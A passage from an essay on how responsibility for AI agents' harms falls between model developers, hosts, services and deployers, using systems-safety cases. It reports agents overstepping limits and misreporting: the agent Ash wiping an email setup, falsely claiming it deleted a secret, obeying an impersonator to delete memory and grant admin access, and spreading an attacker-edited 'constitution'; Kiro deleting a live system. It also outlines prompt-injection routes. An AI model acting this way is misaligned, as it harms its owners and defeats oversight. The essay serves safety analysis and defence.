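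Certification would also need somebody to set the standard and check agents against it. To stop the false invoice, the standard would have to cover the check on payees, which needs the joinery firm's own supplier list. A certifier could test whether the vendor's product has a place for that list, but not whether the firm has filled it in.

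## Harms that fall between the layers

Suppose the joinery firm has filled in its supplier list, the vendor enforces it, the bank checks every token and the developer has trained the model well. Everyone has met their responsibilities under a written division of duties. The firm can still be harmed, because the division lists duties for each part and some harms come from how the parts combine.

### Accidents without a broken part

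Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 2004, Nancy Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that many modern accidents come from interactions among parts that have not failed.

One of her examples is a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

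Every component had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson concludes that safety, unlike reliability, is a property of the whole system rather than of a single part. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but can't call the valve safe without knowing what it is connected to.

Leveson's own remedy suggests that dividing duties among parts can still work. Once someone has noticed the danger, preventing it becomes an ordinary duty for the software, which must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. But someone has to study the plant as a whole to notice the danger, and that job isn't on a list of duties for valves and software.

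Leveson also describes problems that arise where two groups' duties meet. At an iron and steel plant, a signal that informed transport workers about the blast furnace stopped working, and each department waited for the other to fix it. In the steel industry, the researcher Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked on the same thing, although these were a small share of all areas. Another researcher suggested that the problem grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their common manager. The joinery firm's vendor, bank and model developer have no common manager.

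### Three useful tools

The best-known example for agents is the "lethal trifecta", a term from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out.

Suppose the joinery firm connects its assistant to a mailbox, a web browser and a payroll service that shows wages only to authorised users. A stranger then sends an email asking the assistant to look up everyone's wages and open a web address that contains them. If the model follows the request, the stranger's web server records the wages. All three tools have worked as intended, and three different companies may have supplied them. Each connection was sensible when the office manager made it, but adding the browser changed the risk of the two tools she already had.

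Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Their vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They could do this because each vendor controlled the combination of capabilities in its product. When users mix tools themselves, Willison writes, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you". That is true of the toolmakers, but the host's vendor could protect users, because its software has a list of every connected tool and could refuse to run all three together.

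The trifecta also leaves out some dangerous combinations. The thief with the white text needs only a mailbox that accepts his invoice and a tool that can pay it. Some combinations don't need an attacker. *OpenAgentFlow* describes three agents that together leak payroll data, though each does ordinary office work. An accounting agent reads the data, a finance agent puts the result into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer.

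### How an agent lost its owner's mailbox

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for failures of this kind in a live system. They gave each of six agents an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and a virtual machine, then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, and could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The study describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five attempts that the agents withstood. It gives no failure rates because it was designed to find out what can go wrong.

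In the first case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered a "nuclear" solution, resetting the entire email account on its machine. After she approved this twice, Ash reset the account, which wiped out a mail setup that had taken a long time to install. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox at Proton, the mail provider.

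| Party | What it had to go on | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's model | The conversation, and notes that named Chris as the owner | Refusing, asking Chris, or suggesting that Natalie change her password |
| Discord and email | Messages and the accounts that sent them | Very little, since neither service had a record of who owned Ash |
| Mail software and Proton | Individual commands and the stored mail | A command for deleting one email |
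| OpenClaw, the host | Ash's commands, and the name of its owner | Holding destructive commands until Chris approved them |
| Chris and the research team, the deployer | The agent's purpose and permissions, but not this conversation as it happened | Restricting which commands Ash could run |

Chris responded, "You broke my toy", and reinstalled the mail software by hand. Ash posted its own version of events on a social network for agents, declaring that "Nuclear options work". Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with Natalie, Ash, Chris, OpenClaw's developers or the model's provider, but leave the question open.

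Some of them were at fault. The research team had deliberately left the agents unrestricted, and a rule requiring the owner's approval for destructive commands would have saved the mailbox. But the case resembles the chemical reactor in one way. A missing delete tool is usually just a nuisance. Combined with unrestricted commands, it left Ash with only a drastic remedy. Someone who reviewed only the mail software, or only the permissions, could easily have missed this.

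Ash falsely reported success after running a command, without checking Proton's mailbox. Similar false reports also occurred in earlier major accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island. Operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, but according to Leveson, the signal showed only that the valve had power.

### The dispute over AWS Cost Explorer

The second incident took place inside Amazon, which made the agent, employed the engineer who used it and ran the service that went down. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* later reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the interruption. According to The Decoder's account of that report, Kiro deleted and recreated a system that customers used.

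The newspaper relied on four unnamed people. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also described a second event, but Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon blamed the December interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In a blog post quoted by GeekWire, the company traced the problem to a "misconfigured role" (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

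Each layer could apparently have prevented the interruption:

- **The model** could have proposed a smaller repair, if the newspaper's account is right.
- **The host**, Kiro, asks for authorisation before any action by default, according to the AWS spokesperson in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting.
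- **The service** accepted the command because the role allowed it. A requirement for a second person's approval would have held it back, and Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access.
- **The deployer**, in this case Amazon's own engineering team, had given the engineer broader permissions than expected.

None of the public statements identifies a fault in the protocol, which presumably delivered a valid command with valid credentials.

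Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system, but that doesn't make the agent irrelevant. Leveson discusses a similar argument about an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon when the computer needed "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains. One could blame the pilot's haste, the airline's training, the mismatch between the chart and the computer, or the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. Each explanation accounts for the whole sequence of events, so the choice of just one may depend more on the investigator than on the crash. Leveson adds that investigators who want to assign blame often stop once they have found someone suitable.

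Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame only the engineer, though the unnamed sources may have had their own reasons to blame only the agent. Outsiders can't check either account because Amazon kept its internal report private. But the new peer review suggests that the company found problems beyond one engineer's permissions.

The two accounts are also compatible. Leveson warns of accidents in which one part of a system changes and the others do not. For example, doctors programmed early pacemakers while adult patients lay still, and the safety analysis no longer held when children began to receive them. Similarly, a role with excessive permissions may have been tolerable when a cautious engineer typed every command, but it became riskier once an agent could use it unsupervised.

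### Combinations that no one reviews

MCP's rules apply to each server separately, and CoSAI holds the application developer responsible for the data connections in its product. If an office manager herself adds a payroll tool to an agent that already has access to a mailbox and a browser, it's unclear who has to reassess that earlier access.

The simplest proposal is to bar an agent from having all three parts of the trifecta at once. The Frontier Model Forum suggests several ways to do this for an email agent, such as accepting mail only from trusted senders or sending mail only to approved recipients. Software can enforce either rule without interpreting any text. But an assistant with access to private files could then no longer both read strangers' enquiries and answer them, which is much of what a small firm wants from it.

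OpenAgentFlow offers a more flexible check, using software that records sensitive values as agents retrieve them. If one agent looks up a phone number and another is about to email it, the software can match the number to its record and block the message, even though the second agent has no record of where the number came from. In a small test with three chains of actions, it blocked the unsafe reuse of data and allowed the safe chain. On 300 cases that the researchers wrote, it blocked 95.35% of the actions it should have stopped and 7.81% of harmless ones. On an emulated Android phone, it blocked 82.5% of attacks.

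Some of the errors came from disguised values, such as a number written in an unusual form. The check can enforce a rule about a combination across many agents, but someone must first think of the rule, for example that payroll data must not leave the company.

### Parts without a capable owner

Written divisions of responsibility assume that somebody competent fills each role. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall or update those copies. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that further training on very few examples can undo a model's safety training. They describe safety as a responsibility shared by model providers and agent builders, and they want external guardrails in case the model fails. With a downloaded model, nearly all of that responsibility falls to the builder, who may be one person.

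Abandoned tool servers have the same problem, since CoSAI can make a developer accountable for connecting to one but can't supply a maintainer. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, every agent has an Agent Owner, but that person may not be able to secure it. Chris, who would have been the owner of the agent Ash under that model, worked with AI researchers and still lost his mail setup because of a colleague's persistent requests.

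According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers now route connections through directories of vetted tools, and users can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. These checks would catch some abandoned or malicious tools, but not a tool that changes after approval. Wibowo and Polyzos also consider registration, vetting and governance necessary for any network where agents from different organisations cooperate. They set out principles for such a network in their survey but do not say who would pay for the vetting.

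A host's vendor could cover part of this gap by blocking tools that no longer have a maintainer. The hardest case is an individual who runs a downloaded model in a free host with free tools, because no company in the chain has a customer to protect. The only safeguards left are those at the services the agent contacts, such as the individual's bank.

### Delegation to other organisations' agents

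Suppose the joinery firm's assistant asks the timber merchant's agent to arrange a delivery, and that agent passes the job to a courier's agent. A2A leaves each receiving agent to apply its own policy. The Cloud Security Alliance would trace accountability back to the joinery firm, which has no control over the other two agents. The Frontier Model Forum points out that login standards such as OAuth assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, but here the courier's agent has to work out whom it is acting for.

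*Agents of Chaos* shows how easily this goes wrong even on one chat service. An attacker changed his Discord display name to "Chris". In a channel where Ash had already interacted with him, Ash checked his permanent user ID and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. Ash followed his instructions to delete its own memory files and give him administrative access.

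Storing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would probably have prevented this, since checking that ID had worked in the first channel. But the ID exists only on Discord, and a courier's agent would need something that works everywhere.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document on GitHub. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also sent another agent the link without being asked, which extended the researcher's influence to an agent he had never approached. GitHub and Ash's memory had both worked as they should, since GitHub let an author edit his own file and the memory kept a link.

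Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities in an initiative it announced in February 2026. They doubt whether current agents can support such standards. Multi-CaMeL, which separates instructions from outside data as agents delegate, stopped every attack in its tests, but the agents tested all belonged to one system. Verifying identity and separating instructions from data would not settle whether the merchant's agent was allowed to hire a courier at the joinery firm's expense. AP2's signed mandates could record that permission for payments, if the firm had specified it.

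### Records that stop at the company's edge

If the courier then bills the joinery firm for the wrong address, the evidence of what went wrong may be spread across three companies' logs. MCP recommends logging and offers optional trace identifiers, and CoSAI lists the evidence each kind of supplier should produce. Neither requires the courier to show its records to a firm it has no contract with.

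The Frontier Model Forum expects current monitoring systems to struggle as well, because their designers assumed that people would start most actions. The Forum wants methods that follow an agent and its sub-agents through long tasks without exposing users' private information. Tracking and privacy conflict here, because the records that would explain the bill may also contain details of the courier's other customers.

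OpenAgentFlow keeps its records outside the agents and doesn't rely on an agent's account of where a value came from. This is sensible, given Ash's claim to have deleted the secret. It passed 19 of 20 tests of this protection, including some with forged information. But it records only the actions that pass through it, so the firm would need the merchant and the courier to install compatible software.

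Shapira and colleagues cite a broader proposal by Chan and others for shared "agent infrastructure" that would link actions to identities, report incidents and reverse harmful actions, much as shared protocols already secure web connections. Until that exists, the joinery firm could ask the merchant to commit by contract to keeping records of delegated work and to getting the same commitment from the courier. Those records still might not reach the people who need them, as happened with Amazon's unpublished report.

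### Stopping the whole chain

CoSAI asks for regular tests of the emergency stop on highly autonomous agents. The joinery firm could use such a stop to halt its own assistant, but the merchant's and courier's agents would keep acting on whatever they had already received.

According to Leveson, controlling a system requires a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how it works and information about its current state. In the delivery chain, the joinery firm has the goal but little of the rest. The courier can stop the van but may not know that anything is wrong.

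Even two agents on the same server can be awkward to stop. In another of the Discord experiments, a researcher asked Ash and an agent called Flux to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Flux also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. The owner would have had to find and stop that job as well as the conversation.

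Falco, citing Leveson, argues for a shared safety network that could disconnect a faulty device. Somebody would have to run the network and everyone else would have to accept its decisions, which seems plausible within a city but much less so among unrelated companies.

Making a stop less urgent may be more practical. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes much of the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. In the joinery firm's case, a bank could hold first payments to a new account for a day, and a merchant could wait for confirmation before its agent hires anyone. Both measures would slow honest business, but neither requires one party to control the entire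 chain.

### Three safeguards that each miss a tenth

The usual answer to these gaps is to layer safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks defeat all three, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose each of the three safeguards still misses 10% of attacks, but 2% of attacks defeat all three and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. About 2.05% of attacks then get through, roughly twenty times as many as under full independence. If no attack defeated all three, none would get through, so defenders benefit from choosing safeguards with different weaknesses.

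Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off every engine's oil plugs. The engines were backups for one another but shared their maintenance. Backups can also encourage risk-taking. The space shuttle Challenger had a second sealing ring behind the first in each joint, which helped convince managers that a launch in cold weather would be safe. The failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

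Agents can share a weakness in the same way, and two that rely on the same account to verify identity provide little more protection than one. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the claim, and each treated the other's agreement as further evidence. They then confirmed their judgement by asking whoever was using the Discord account. They were right, but a real thief would have given the same answer.

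In the false invoice case, a well-trained model, an attack classifier and a second model that summarises the payment for the manager might all process the same white text, so wording that deceives one has a decent chance of deceiving the others. A supplier list at the bank does not share this weakness, because nothing written on an invoice can change it. But it fails when the dishonest bookkeeper adds his own company, and a second copy of the list in the host would fail too. Catching him takes a different kind of information, such as a delivery record from someone who has seen the timber.

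OpenAgentFlow's tests give some evidence that mixing different kinds of safeguard helps. When a language model alone judged every action in the AgentDojo benchmark, it caught 98.58% of the unsafe actions but also interfered with 11.41% of the safe ones. Putting fixed rules in front of the same model cut interference with safe actions to 1.96%, while the share of unsafe actions caught fell slightly, to 96.59%. Fewer false alarms matter because people tire of them. However, the tests used recorded attacks, and an attacker who knew the rules could look for the 3.41% of unsafe actions that the system missed.

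An extra layer can also introduce its own fault. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Fable 5.1's fallback to an older, less resistant model may be a milder case.
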